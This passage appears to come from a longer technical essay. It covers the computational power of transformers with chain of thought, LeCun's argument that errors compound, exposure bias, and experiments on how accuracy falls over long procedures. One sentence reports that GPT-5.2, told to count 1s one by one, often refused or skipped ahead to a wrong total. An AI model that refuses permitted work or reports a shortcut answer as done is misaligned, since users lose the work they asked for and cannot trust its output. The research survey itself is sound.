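Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that some transformer can simulate t steps of any given Turing machine by writing t tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine can reproduce a trace of t tokens on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps. These results give the following picture:

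| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a finite automaton can solve, and nothing that requires much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

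A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and updates its state after reading each symbol. The rotation task is an example with 60 states. For traces of about log n steps, Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter limit that keeps such transformers within TC⁰, so a very short trace adds little to what they can compute.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the network writes tokens that record each change the Turing machine makes, but not the whole tape. To find the symbol under the head, the network adds up the past head movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. This is like working out a Tower of Hanoi position from the list of moves alone.

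The construction assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and trace. It also assumes that each attention head gives equal weight to every token it attends to and none to the others, that heads can't attend to the current token, and that the network can normalise selected parts of its internal data. The upper limits in the table hold without these last three assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta also cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the smoother kind of attention used in practice can simulate any Turing machine if they can write without limit. Real models have fixed precision and a finite context window, so all these theorems describe an idealised family of networks.

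Extra steps continue to add power beyond the lengths in the table. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that, for any reasonable trace length r of at least n and any ε > 0, transformers can solve strictly more problems with r^(1+ε) steps than with r. For example, some problems are solvable with n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations alone show only that r⁹ steps are better than r. To sharpen this result, Le and colleagues padded inputs with meaningless symbols, which makes the same number of steps smaller relative to the input. If two neighbouring step counts solved the same problems, repeated padding would make distant step counts equivalent too, contradicting the earlier result. The proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't identify a familiar one.

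### Problems that need long traces

For some familiar problems, theorists have proved a minimum number of written steps. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied idealised transformers in which each attention head reads exactly one position. Such a transformer needs a trace whose length grows at least in proportion to n to decide whether a string of n bits contains an even number of 1s. The proof fixes some input bits so that they capture the attention of every head. If the trace is too short, the transformer's answer no longer depends on the remaining bits, so it gets some inputs wrong, because flipping any bit changes the correct answer.

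Amiri and colleagues proved similar limits for finding the median of a list, computing the middle digit of a product, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. They also found traces that nearly match these limits. Long multiplication takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers, but a method based on the Fourier transform needs only about n log n.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, used a different idealisation, which limits how much information can pass from earlier to later parts of the text while the model produces one token. They proved that the trace must grow at least in proportion to the input for three problems: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding two numbers in a list whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number, and finding a path in a network. But deciding whether the number of 1s is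 even is easy in their framework, because a single bit summarises everything read so far. Such lower bounds therefore depend on the idealisation behind them, and they may not hold for real transformers.

Tomlinson and colleagues' experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 nevertheless fit the theory. For each problem, they tested 500 examples at each of several sizes, up to 101. With reasoning switched off, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. When they switched off the hidden reasoning and asked for a written chain of thought of 50 or 100 words, accuracy on the number and path problems recovered only partly. With a 200-word chain, accuracy was nearly perfect even at the largest size.

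### Easier algorithms for the same puzzle

The choice of algorithm also affects the length of the trace and the difficulty of each step. *Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, treats puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as a search for a path through a network of positions. The Tower of Hanoi has 3ⁿ positions with n disks, or 59,049 with ten. A general search has to keep a record of the positions it has visited, but the puzzle's regular structure allows much simpler methods.

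The position can also be calculated without following the earlier moves. After m moves of the shortest solution, disk k has moved ⌊(m + 2^(k−1)) / 2^k⌋ times, where the brackets mean rounding down, and each disk never changes direction as it moves around the pegs. For the three-disk puzzle after five moves, this gives the same position as the trace shown earlier. Disk 1 has moved three times and is back on peg 0, and disks 2 and 3 have moved once each, to pegs 1 and 2.

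*Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles* proves that small transformers can express certain simple algorithms of this kind more easily than general search algorithms. It also reports that language models given these algorithms were substantially more accurate and solved larger puzzles before their accuracy collapsed. Shojaee and colleagues gave models recursive and backtracking programs, but these barely helped, so an algorithm seems to help when a model can apply it without keeping track of much.

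### A general-purpose computer built from a language model

The theorems above concern networks with ideal weights. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, instead studied an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used it to run a Lag system, a simple model of computation from the 1960s that stores its memory as a string of symbols. In their version, each step has three parts:

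1. Read the first two symbols of the string and find the rule for that pair.
2. Add the one or two symbols that the rule specifies to the end of the string.
3. Delete the first symbol.

Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system of this kind can simulate any Turing machine. They applied their construction to a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program given a suitable encoding, and obtained a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols.

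To complete the argument, Schuurmans and colleagues tested Gemini on each of the 2,027 pairs, using a fixed prompt that contained all the rules. Under greedy decoding, every output was correct. This finite test covers runs of any length because each request contains only the fixed prompt and one pair, assuming that the same request always produces the same reply.

A separate program has to store the string, select the next pair, send a new request and append the reply to the far end. Schuurmans and colleagues consider this a natural extension of autoregressive decoding, because the program makes no decisions about the computation. But it differs from ordinary text generation, in which the model continues from the end of its own text. Here the model looks up entries in a table, while the program manages the memory and gives the model a clean context for every step.

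The method is also extremely slow. For a string of n symbols, moving the simulated tape head one cell to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n rule applications, or 980,400 when n is 100.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and repeated the test successfully with Llama 4, Meta's open-weight model. They also tested untrained networks with random weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained separate components to translate symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, these networks also applied every rule correctly.

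Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model's computational power accessible through ordinary language but doesn't create it. They also argue that the failures reported in other studies come from poor prompts rather than inherent limits. This second conclusion is too strong for models that write long traces, because a suitable prompt for a computable procedure may exist without anyone being able to find it. And if even a random network can be universal, we can't infer from a model's universality that it follows instructions reliably, or even at all.

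### Possible weights, trained weights and sampled runs

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem establishes only that some set of weights can run a procedure. It does not establish that training will find those weights, or that text sampled from the trained model will follow the procedure at every step.

Even when a network could run a procedure in principle, training often teaches it something else. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studied networks deep enough to determine whether two points in a graph are connected. After training on random graphs, the networks answered perfectly on similar graphs but failed badly on a graph made of two separate chains. They had partly learned shortcuts that worked on the training examples, although they could learn the proper algorithm from the right data.

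He and colleagues found a similar gap in a variant of their rotation task that a constant-depth circuit can solve. Without written steps, their trained networks reached only 25% accuracy on lists of 128. Networks that wrote down only some of the intermediate orientations did no better than chance, even though a four-layer network could track about 30 rotations in a single pass. This result probably also reflects a failure of training.

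A trained model may also not use an ability it has. With its hidden reasoning on, GPT-5.2 could decide almost perfectly whether a string had more 1s than 0s. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned that reasoning off and told it to count the 1s one by one in its reply, it often refused or skipped ahead to a wrong total.

Even when a model attempts the procedure, it can go wrong on simple steps. He and colleagues gave the rotation task to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with a prompt that listed the result of every rotation from every orientation, so each step was a table lookup. The model found the correct final orientation for 62% of lists with four rotations and 29% of lists with eight. If any wrong step spoils the answer, 62% over four steps corresponds to about 89% accuracy per step. In *A model of errors in transformers*, models received detailed pseudocode for choosing numbers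 from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbours. The models could easily describe the algorithm, but their accuracy fell as the lists grew.

The theorems can't rule out such errors because they treat a transformer as a function that produces one definite token for each text, ignoring the risk of sampling a wrong one. Long traces also can't be checked the way Schuurmans and colleagues checked Gemini. Their model received only 2,027 different requests, whereas a model that writes a whole trace has a new and longer context at every step.

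The Gemini construction depends heavily on greedy decoding. If sampling made Gemini choose a wrong output once in a million lookups on average, it would have only about a 38% chance of completing without error the 980,400 lookups needed to move the tape head one cell to the right.

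## The argument that small errors accumulate

The 38% figure for Gemini is the chance of one correct lookup raised to the power of the number of lookups. The same calculation underlies the best-known argument that language models can't be reliable over long outputs. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented the argument in March 2023 at the New York University debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* and has repeated it since.

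### LeCun's argument

Picture every text a model could write as a path through a tree, which branches at each point into all the possible next tokens. The correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, defines e as the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

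P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This falls exponentially towards zero as n grows, and LeCun concludes that only a major redesign could fix the problem. In posts about the 2023 debate, which *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces with notes in Japanese, he grants that training can make e smaller but holds that it can't remove the problem, and that a solution would need models that don't write one token after another.

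The Harvard slide also refers to *Faith and Fate* by Dziri and colleagues (2023), which applies an early form of the argument to compositional tasks, where a model has to combine many smaller results. The exponent is then the number of those results instead of the number of tokens. For example, multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes n² single-digit products. If a model gets each product right with probability 0.99, and one wrong product spoils the answer, it succeeds 96% of the time with two digits, 37% with ten and 2% with twenty.

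### From step accuracy to horizon length

Let p be the probability of getting one step right, so that p = 1 − e if e now refers to steps. A run of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. To find the length at which this falls to a chosen level s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula for a model with constant, independent step accuracy that never corrects itself. At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At 99.9% it is about 693. The table shows the chance of a run without error:

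| Steps | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 93% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 196 | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| 693 | 0.09% | 50% | 93% |
| 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

The earlier estimate of 99.3% accuracy per move for DeepSeek-R1 gives a 50% horizon of about 99 moves, which is enough for six disks (63 moves) but not seven (127).

A 50% horizon is a lenient standard. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step has a 50% horizon of 693 steps but a 99% horizon of only 10. To have a 99% chance of completing the seven moves of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model needs 99.86% accuracy per move. For the 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle, its error rate must be no higher than about one in 100,000 moves.

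When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is close to 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A defender of LeCun, whom the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes at length, considers this a poor return, since halving the error rate would be an outstanding achievement and would "merely" double the length. Sinha and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same formula. Near perfect accuracy, a small gain Δp lengthens the 50% horizon by about

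ΔH ≈ ln(2) / (1 − p)² × Δp

Because of the squared term, the same improvement in step accuracy adds many more steps to the horizon when accuracy is already high. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347. A test that scores single steps would show a gain of 0.1 percentage points in both cases. Sinha and colleagues point out that a horizon can therefore keep doubling even as the gains in step accuracy shrink. To have horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, a model needs accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

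The size of e also depends on what counts as a step. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of an error-free output falls to 50% after about 70 tokens if the error rate is 1% per token, and after about 700 tokens if it is 0.1%. At ten tokens per Hanoi move, 700 tokens is only 70 moves, and a seemingly negligible error rate of 0.1% per token becomes a potentially serious rate of about 1% per move.

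### What the formula takes for granted

Applied to a whole text, the formula rests on five premises:

- Every token matters, so a mistake anywhere spoils the answer.
- The error rate is the same at every position.
- Success at one step is independent of success at the others.
- The model never repairs an error.
- Only one continuation is right at each point.

LeCun has been open about independence. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, and according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, a slide from September 2025 states it explicitly. But the argument can do without it. By the chain rule, the probability of an error-free run is exactly

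p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where pₜ is the probability that step t is right, given that all the earlier steps were right. If none of these probabilities exceeds 1 − e, their product can't exceed (1 − e)ⁿ, however the errors depend on one another. In particular, a model that becomes less accurate after its first mistake is no less likely to complete an error-free run, because a run with a first mistake has already failed.

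Dependence between errors does make average step accuracy a poor guide to how often a model completes a whole procedure correctly. Suppose a model makes no errors in half of its runs and gets 2% of steps wrong in the other half, perhaps because it has misread the task. Its average step accuracy is 99%, but it completes 196 steps without error 51% of the time, compared with 14% in the table.

The error rate doesn't have to be constant either, as long as it stays above some minimum. Without a minimum, the conclusion can fail. For example, if the chance of an error at step t were 0.01 / t², a run of any length would have a better than 98% chance of success. It is hard to imagine the error rate shrinking that quickly in the Tower of Hanoi, where move 900 takes the same kind of work as move 9. The rate could also rise. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found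 that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays nearly perfect up to a certain length and then falls faster than any constant rate would predict. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. If each earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the current error rate, the rate at step t is roughly q × (1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate when all earlier steps are correct. This formula is only an intuition and has not been fitted to data.

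Experiments can test whether models repair their errors, but the answer also affects what e means. In LeCun's picture, a token leaves the tree of correct answers only if no continuation leads to a correct answer. If an answer that makes a mistake and then corrects it counts as correct, the mistaken token never left the tree. e is then the rate of errors that the model fails to repair, which could be far lower than its overall error rate. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which a run can return to the correct track, but reports no results.

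When the aim is to execute a procedure faithfully, one wrong step makes the run a failure, even if the model corrects it two lines later. The premise that errors cannot be repaired is therefore true by definition. The premise can be disputed only when the aim is to reach the right result.

The formula also applies to a clerk copying figures or a processor executing instructions, so it isn't specific to writing one token at a time. Processors have an extremely low error rate, and a careful clerk checks the totals to catch mistakes. LeCun's conclusion that models must stop being autoregressive therefore needs a further reason to think that e can't become small enough for the task, or that nothing will catch the errors.

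### A few tokens that carry the risk

Some tokens are much easier to get right than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the usual formula goes wrong by averaging over all of them. They separate *key tokens*, whose correctness depends on distant context or general knowledge, from the rest, which grammar and the nearby text almost determine. If a text of n tokens has k key tokens with error rate a, and the others have error rate b, then

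P(correct) ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues expect b to approach zero as context accumulates, so that reliability depends on the key tokens. Their estimate of the share of key tokens comes mainly from a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, which found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 90 key tokens. If these have an error rate of 1% and the others are always correct, the whole text would be correct 40% of the time. With a 1% error rate on all 1,000 tokens, it would be correct 0.004% of the time.

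Most of that improvement comes from assuming fewer errors, since the first case has 0.9 expected errors and the second has ten. Concentrating the same ten expected errors on the 90 key tokens would not reduce the risk, because each of those tokens would have an error rate of 11% and the text would be correct only 0.003% of the time.

A small share of key tokens also doesn't change the shape of the decline. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the chance of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than n:

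| Growth of k | Decline in the chance of a correct text |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | Exponential |
| Proportional to √n | Slower than exponential |
| Proportional to log n | A power of n, such as 1/n |
| Stops at a maximum | None beyond that point |

They offer this as a hypothesis because even a book-length argument contains a limited number of critical decisions. The hypothesis is hard to reconcile with their description of the share k/n as small and stable, since a stable share means that k grows in proportion to n.

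*Beyond Exponential Decay* contains no new experiments and takes its measurements from other studies. These include the 9% figure and a finding that changing 5% to 10% of carefully chosen tokens can flip a model's decision. Those studies show which parts of a text a model relies on when it reads, not where it makes errors when it writes. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark, and that they based their predicted rates of decline on argument rather than fitting them to data.

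The distinction between key tokens and other tokens is still useful for a procedure. In "Disk 1, peg 2 to peg 1", the model will almost certainly get the words right once the format is established, and only the three numbers are likely to go wrong. But every move adds three more numbers, so k grows in proportion to the number of moves. Counting errors per step instead of per token already accounts for the easy tokens, and a long run is still as exposed to accumulating error as before. The objection is stronger for essays, where a model may settle the main points early.

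### More than one right continuation

LeCun's own version allows for a set of correct answers, so it doesn't need the premise that only one continuation is right. Some other versions come close to needing it. One commenter on *Contra LeCun* argues that if a model's distribution differs consistently from that of human writing, the differences in log-probability add up over the tokens. As the text gets longer, the model's output becomes exponentially less probable, as a piece of human writing, than a genuine text of the same length. The commenter infers that the model soon reaches contexts its training hasn't prepared it for.

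Another commenter replies that each step only has to make sense, even if the text differs from what a person would have written. If a model writes "disk 1 goes to peg 2" where most people write "move disk 1 to peg 2", its text becomes less typical with every line without becoming wrong. Improbable text can still lead a model into errors, but that claim needs separate evidence.

The number of correct continuations varies greatly with the task. A programmer can write the same function in many ways, so errors in the code are much rarer than departures from one reference text. In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution requires a particular move from each position, so the premise is nearly true for a faithful execution, apart from differences in wording. Reaching the goal is easier, because a run can take a detour and still get there, as in the eight-move solution described earlier.

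### Training on other people's correct steps

A similar argument was made earlier about imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. In the simplest method, behaviour cloning, the system trains only on situations that the expert encountered. If the expert is a driver who stays in the middle of the road, the recordings never show how to get back from the verge, so a system that drifts there has no example to follow.

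Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the resulting cost that grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. Let a learner err with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

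T² × ε

One factor of T comes from the learner's T opportunities to make its first error, each with a probability of about ε. The other comes from the steps after that error, up to T of them, which the learner may get wrong because it may be in situations it never saw in training. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a learner whose errors didn't affect later steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average, whereas the bound allows 10. With the same ε and T = 1,000, the bound allows every step to be wrong.

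Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth really is quadratic. The expected number of mistakes there is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to 4.7 for the same numbers. A running record of whether a string has had an even or odd number of 1s so far behaves in exactly this way. One faulty update makes every later line wrong, until a second faulty update happens to cancel it.

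By LeCun's formula, about 10% of such runs contain at least one error. The quadratic growth comes from counting the wrong steps in each failed run. If we judge each update on its own, as Sinha and colleagues do to measure step accuracy, the model in this example still scores 99.9%.

Cost grows only linearly with length, with the extra cost at most u × T × ε, if two conditions hold. The learner's error rate must be ε in the situations its own actions lead to, and a single deviation must add no more than a fixed amount u to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues aim to meet the first condition with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations that arise, and the learner is trained again with those answers added to its data. They used DAgger to teach programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros.

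Predicting the next token of human documents is a form of behaviour cloning, so the quadratic bound is relevant to a model's first phase of training. It is less relevant to reasoning models, which receive rewards for responses they wrote themselves and so train on their own mistakes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reopened the question of whether behaviour cloning has this disadvantage compared with methods that let the learner consult the expert.

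### Measuring the mismatch in GPT-2

*Exposure bias* is the mismatch between the real text a language model trains on and the model's own text, which it continues when generating. Researchers disagreed for years about whether it mattered. Some studies confirmed an effect, but a 2019 study by Tianxing He and colleagues found that models tended to recover by themselves. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora, El Asri and colleagues tried to settle the dispute using definitions from imitation learning. If ε is the average error per token on real text, the total error over T generated tokens should lie between Tε, when errors don't accumulate, and T²ε in the worst case.

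Arora and colleagues tested the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which has 117 million parameters. The expert was a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia articles. The test model received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages and continued each passage to a length of up to 512 tokens. At every position, the researchers compared the probabilities the two models gave to the next token. An "error" here is therefore a difference between two distributions, not a false statement or a wrong step.

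Total error grew faster than the length of the text, and the excess over Tε depended on how the computer chose the tokens:

| Method of choosing tokens | Error in excess of Tε |
|---|---|
| Beam search (keeping the five most probable texts so far) | 70% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% |

Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic and see this as confirmation of the theory. GPT-2 did get worse on its own text, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much smaller than in the worst case. For a text of 512 tokens, the quadratic bound, T²ε, is 512 times Tε, the total if errors did not accumulate. The measured total for greedy decoding was only 1.6 times Tε.

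The ranking of the methods may seem surprising, since greedy decoding removes the chance of drawing an unlikely token. But GPT-2 tended to fall into loops when it always took the most probable token. In one example, it kept repeating a sentence about a broken naval blockade. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps prevent such loops. The result doesn't carry over to procedures, where only one move is right and a random departure from a correct prediction is an error.

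Arora and colleagues also found that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts real text, correlated almost perfectly with the error per token (0.9997) but only weakly with the accumulated error (0.40). A developer who tests only how well a model predicts the next token after correct text can therefore miss much of the error that accumulates when the model continues its own text.

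### A theorem that rules out repair

In July 2026, Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, put the argument in general mathematical form, with two separate limits. One is a *reliability ceiling*, the share of the uncertainty about the output that the prompt removes:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the prompt resolves. A request for a poem leaves much open, so R* is well below 1 and no model can be sure of producing the poem the user wanted. But a prompt that gives the number of disks and the rule for moving them determines every line of a Hanoi trace. R* is therefore 1, as it is for arithmetic and formal proofs in Majumdar's classification, and the ceiling does not rule out perfect reliability.

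The other limit comes from generating text token by token. Majumdar counts an output as acceptable while its distance from a reference answer stays within a set tolerance. Suppose that, at every point of a run that is still acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance on its own. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most

γ(L) × e^(−εL)

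The factor γ(L) is at most 1, and it shrinks when small earlier deviations have used up part of the tolerance. If γ is 1 and ε is 0.01, the limit for 196 tokens is 14%, the same as LeCun's formula gives.

The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. It takes the minimum error rate ε as given, so it can't show that further training won't reduce it. Majumdar also assumes that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference, which means that later tokens never undo an error. This is reasonable for a list of moves in which every line counts, but wrong when only the result matters and a reasoning model notices a faulty line, reworks it and gives the correct result. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether models recover from mistakes. Majumdar separately considers an outside checker that resets the text when it finds a mistake.

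Majumdar also argues that errors do more harm in poetry, where distant words depend on one another, than in code, where most dependencies are local. The proof gives an exponential lower bound on γ for outputs with local dependencies and an exponential upper bound for outputs with distant ones. But γ can't fall faster than exponentially for any output, so the lower bound alone doesn't show that errors do less harm in code.

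The Tower of Hanoi also fits this contrast poorly. When a trace records the position after every move, the dependencies are local, since each line depends directly only on the one before it. But a wrong third move still changes the starting position for every later move.

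## How the error rate changes as a run gets longer

If the error rate is constant, a model is as likely to get the thousandth step right as the first. Average accuracy can fall late in a run for two reasons. The model may become less accurate even when every earlier step is right, which shortens its horizon length. Or it may become less accurate only after its first mistake, which doesn't change its horizon length but can lead to many more mistakes.

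### A running total with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that distinguishes these cases. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names one or more words, and the model has to look up their values, add them to a running total and reply with the new total. In the example from the prompt, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the total after the first turn is 57. In the next turn, "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring it down to −39.

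The user chooses which words to look up and the dictionary gives their values, so the model doesn't need a plan or outside knowledge. The only state it has to track is one number, which it wrote in its previous reply.

Sinha's team gave one word per turn to Alibaba's Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion). The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its 100 runs by turn 15. Its accuracy per turn must have averaged no more than about 95.5% over those turns. The trends were much the same at temperature zero, so random sampling doesn't explain them.

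Larger models carried out the procedure correctly for much longer than smaller ones from the same family. The task doesn't require the extra knowledge that larger models can store, which researchers often give as the reason size helps. Size apparently also makes a model more reliable at repeating something it can already do.

Models stayed nearly perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they had to look up a value and update the total in the same turn. The main difficulty is therefore keeping track of the state while doing something else.

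### Correct and corrupted histories

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversations went on. Like step accuracy, this measure scores each update on its own, so the decline can't be the result of old errors making later turns count as failures.

Sinha and colleagues tested how earlier errors affect later accuracy by rewriting the models' previous replies and measuring each model's accuracy at turn 100. In a *healed* history, every earlier total is correct, while in a *corrupted* history, a chosen share of the totals is wrong. All versions of the conversation are the same length, so any difference in accuracy between them comes from the errors in the history.

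With healed histories, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat, which shortens the horizon. The decline was smaller in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. For those three, a constant error rate reasonably describes the first 100 turns of an error-free run.

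Corrupted histories lowered accuracy in all of these models, including the three largest, and accuracy fell further when the histories contained more wrong totals. This is *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to err more often when its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha's group suggests that it comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text is more likely to produce wrong sums after a record full of them, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

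The researchers inserted these errors, so a model's own mistakes might have a stronger or weaker effect. But because they controlled the error rate, the experiment shows that errors in the context cause further errors. A correlation between early and late mistakes would not show this, since harder runs could have more of both.

Suppose self-conditioning lowers a model's accuracy from 99% of updates while its history is correct to 90% after its first mistake. The model completes 200 turns without error in 13% of runs, the same as if its accuracy had stayed at 99%, but the average number of wrong updates per run rises from 2 to about 12. Only the accuracy before the first mistake matters to a user who needs a flawless run, but self-conditioning makes the output much worse for a user who could tolerate or repair an occasional slip.

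Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs of AI agents, which other researchers had annotated. By their estimate, about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled it. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will also repeat a mistake, whether or not its earlier attempts influence it.

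### Reasoning before each answer

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply did not self-condition, meaning that errors in their history did not lead them to make more mistakes. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Telling Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

Two explanations are plausible. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue a pattern of errors. The software also deletes each turn's reasoning before the next turn begins, which may limit the influence of earlier turns. The Qwen3 experiment can't separate these explanations. But a model without such training also lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues removed older turns from its context, so what remains in the context matters. Removing older turns works for a running total because the latest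 total contains everything the model needs from them.

The Qwen3 result applies only to errors in earlier replies. An error in a reasoning model's current chain of thought also stays in the context as the model continues, and the experiment did not test whether such errors lead to more. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, the model had to produce the whole solution in one reply, so the Qwen3 result doesn't rule out self-conditioning as a cause of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's abrupt failure at eight disks.

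### Two thousand additions in one reply

A second experiment measured how many words a model could process in a single turn. For each model, Sinha's team searched for the largest number of words at which it still gave the correct sum in at least 80% of attempts. These are results for models from 2025:

| Model | Words summed at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
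| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without written reasoning, none of the large models tested could handle more than six words. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, whereas DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100.

If every addition had to be right and the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply about 99.99% accuracy per word and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.95%. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only the final sum, so a model could make a mistake in its reasoning, correct it and still succeed. They also used only 20 to 50 attempts per setting for the frontier models. Even with 50 attempts, an observed success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 89%.

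Addition is also an unusually easy procedure because the order of the words doesn't matter. A model can add them in batches, check each batch and combine the results. In principle, a transformer could add a long list in parallel without following the steps in sequence. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and repeated the test with 2 × 2 matrices, whose product depends on their order. No model could reliably multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and the models again did substantially better with it. Written reasoning therefore helps with more than addition, but the figure of 2,176 applies only to addition.

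### Arithmetic procedures of up to 95 steps

In the running-total task, each step uses only the latest total and one new value. Many procedures also need results from further back. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), Panda, Kadasi and colleagues gave models two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 arithmetic steps. Each step combined two earlier results, as in "S₇ = S₆ − S₄", and the model had to return the final result. They tested 15 open models on 55,000 such problems. The models ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to about 1.1 trillion (Kimi K2.5) and included no commercial frontier models.

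Averaged over all the models, the first answer was correct for 63% of five-step procedures but only 20% of 95-step ones. This drop looks like strong evidence that errors accumulate, but it is weak evidence about whether the error rate is constant. With a single constant error rate, 63% accuracy after five steps would fall to about 0.015% after 95, far below the 20% observed.

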